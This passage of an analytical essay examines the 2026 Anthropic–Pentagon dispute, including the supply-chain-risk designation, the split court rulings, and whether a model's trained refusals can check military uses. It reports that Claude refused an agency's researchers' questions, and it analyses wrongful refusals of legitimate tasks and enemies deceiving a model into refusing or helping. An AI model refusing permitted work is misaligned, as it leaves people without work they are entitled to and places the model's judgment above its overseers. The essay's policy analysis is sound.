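A raid in Venezuela added to the distrust. Albergotti reports that Palantir, a defence contractor, used Claude in the operation that captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. An Anthropic employee later asked Palantir about Claude's role, and a Palantir executive, alarmed by the question, reported it to the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing any concern.

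The Pentagon was meanwhile changing its terms for every supplier. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* traces the change to a 9 January instruction from Hegseth on what AI companies must accept. In negotiations, the Pentagon asked for the right to put models to "all lawful uses". Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. Officials said that if the company refused, the Pentagon would force it to supply the model under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, and would also label it a supply-chain risk. The two threats were inconsistent, because together they treated Claude as both essential and too risky to use.

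Amodei refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, which considered the same dispute under different definitions of risk.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
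| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Early ruling | 26 March: for Anthropic | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

Judge Rita Lin in California also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. The Washington judges weighed the harms differently from the start. In April, they compared one company's financial loss with the harm of having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports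 that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

In September the majority held that Hegseth needed only a reasonable concern about the risk, and that Anthropic's good intentions did not matter. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the law as requiring malicious intent.

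The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The firm adds that Anthropic later resolved the problem of refused tasks. The ruling is therefore better evidence of how much freedom the law gives a defence secretary than of how often Claude would fail in an operation.

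The case was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The Pentagon had set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all work involving Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

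Officials told the Post in February that three other suppliers, Google, OpenAI and xAI, had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" terms for unclassified work, and that xAI had also signed for classified systems. Trump's June memorandum then made part of the Pentagon's position government-wide policy. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system the forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. They are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year.

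### Permission in an emergency and unsafe uses

The government's best argument is that a commander who has built a plan around a model cannot stop halfway to negotiate with its supplier, and that the supplier's directors do not answer to any elected official. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier may decline the government's business but cannot expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations". An enemy who knew of such a veto might also try to influence the company.

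This is a strong reason to settle permissions beforehand and to have more than one supplier. It is a weaker reason to demand permission for every lawful use, because most military uses of a language model leave hours or days to find another tool. It is an even weaker reason for the designation. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the government could simply cancel the contract. Cancelling would have ended the Pentagon's direct dependence on the company, whereas the designation also lets the Pentagon order contractors to remove Claude from their defence work.

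Anthropic's best argument is that some uses are unsafe whether or not they are lawful. Amodei said current models are not reliable enough to power autonomous weapons without endangering troops and civilians. In Payne's simulated crises, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive in games with a deadline, which supports the worry that good behaviour in tests may not carry over to combat. Amodei also argued that surveillance law has not kept up with what AI can do with personal data, so the law permits more than legislators intended. As models improve, his objection to weapons could lapse, but his objection to surveillance could grow stronger.

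The Pentagon answers that it has its own rules and does not need a supplier's. An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, casts some doubt on this. The GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are a small sample and some were at an early stage, so the report cannot show how common these problems are. It does show that the principles, which the Pentagon issued in a memo and never made binding, are not yet a dependable safeguard.

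Neither argument is a reason to let a defence secretary and one chief executive settle the question between them. Albergotti cites a Lawfare article arguing that Congress should write the rules. The House and Senate armed services committees both considered provisions on military AI in 2026, but it was unclear whether the more detailed Senate version would become law.

### Contract terms, trained refusals and required approval

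The dispute mixed up three controls that fail in different ways.

| Control | Who sets it | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The supplier and the government together | The government promises not to use the model for certain purposes | A breach that the supplier never hears about |
| Trained refusal | The supplier | The model declines requests like those it learned to decline | A forbidden use made up of harmless-looking requests |
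| Required human approval | The government | The system cannot take the final step until a person approves it | An approver who accepts whatever the screen shows |

Contract terms, a model's trained refusals and a weapon's requirement for human approval can each change without changing the others. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", Claude might still have declined some lawful requests, because signing a contract does not retrain a model. A model with no trained refusals could be used in a weapon that still needs a person to approve each shot. The appeals court relied on both a trained refusal and a contractual objection, although a supplier would have to fix them in different ways.

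Trained refusals are also poorly suited to enforcing a ban on autonomous weapons. A model that labels vehicles in drone pictures has no information about whether an analyst will study the labels or a weapon will act on them. The people who connect the model to the weapon know how the labels will be used, so a requirement for human approval should apply to them. Trump's memorandum would allow such a requirement. It forbids suppliers from keeping a means of disabling the system, but it also requires that the government be able to monitor and correct its AI systems.

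### Can a refusal serve as a second key?

A model that declines to help with a strike is a little like a missile officer who declines to turn a key, but the state has less control over the model's refusal. Under the two-person rule, the state places a second officer at the console and decides exactly what that officer must check. It rehearses the procedure every month and measures how often crews carry it out, and an officer who refuses wrongly has to answer for it. A model's supplier chooses what the model will refuse, and cannot test those refusals on missions kept secret from it. The company can lose its contract, but nobody can question or punish the model afterwards.

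Missile crews check only whether a message is genuine, whereas a model reacts to the content of a request, which an enemy can influence. An enemy might lead a model to refuse a legitimate task by disguising an ammunition store as a hospital, or to help with an unlawful one by disguising a hospital as an ammunition store. A coded lock is much harder to deceive because it responds only to the right number.

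A model's errors would also spread differently from officers' errors. Two officers may make the same mistake, but every copy of a model has the same training, so every unit using it could receive the same wrong refusal on the same day. Suppose a model wrongly declines one legitimate request in 1,000 and an operation involves 200 requests. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong refusal is about 18 per cent. In practice the errors would probably cluster, leaving most operations unaffected and disrupting a few badly.

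What happens after a model refuses a request matters more than how often it refuses. Suppose one request in 10,000 is improper, and the model catches nine in ten of those but also wrongly refuses one legitimate request in 1,000. About eleven refusals in twelve would then be mistakes. If each refusal blocks the work, commanders will want a model that never refuses. If each one goes to an officer who can take over the task, that officer reads about a dozen requests for every improper one found, which is a small burden when there are minutes to spare. Missile defence does not allow that much time, so the forces need to settle its permissions beforehand.

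An outsider can hold a veto over the use of a weapon if both sides plan for it. When the United States stationed Thor missiles in Britain from 1959 to 1963, a British officer held the key for launching and an American officer held the key for arming the warhead. The two governments had agreed on the arrangement, and the American officer was on the base. Anthropic had no officer on duty and no agreed procedure, and the Pentagon had never accepted that the company should have a veto.

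### Whether machines should refuse orders

The 2023 American directive already requires an autonomous weapon to break off an attack, or ask an operator before continuing, if it cannot complete the attack within the time and area its commander intended. Few people object to this form of refusal. The government defined it and can test it, and it returns the decision to a person.

It is harder to justify having a model refuse an order because the order is wrong. Unlike an officer, a machine has no legal duty to disobey unlawful orders, and it often lacks the facts to judge them. A lawful strike and a war crime may produce the same request for coordinates. Letting a model make the final decision would also move moral authority from commanders, whom courts and voters can hold accountable at least indirectly, to the company staff who chose what the model learned.

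Armed forces have always had some protection against bad orders because the people who must carry them out can object. A force whose machines never refuse would lose that protection. Feaver testified that the people who would have to carry out a reckless nuclear order can slow it with questions, and people ordered to conduct illegal surveillance or use troops against political opponents can do the same. If one program does the work of 200 analysts, there are 200 fewer people who might object or tell a court what happened.

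Training models to refuse could replace some of that protection, most usefully against plainly illegal requests that no emergency could justify. The protection would be weak, because the government could switch to a supplier whose model does not refuse. Keeping people in charge of approving the final step protects more and needs no company's consent, but it gives up some of the savings in staff and time that made the software attractive.
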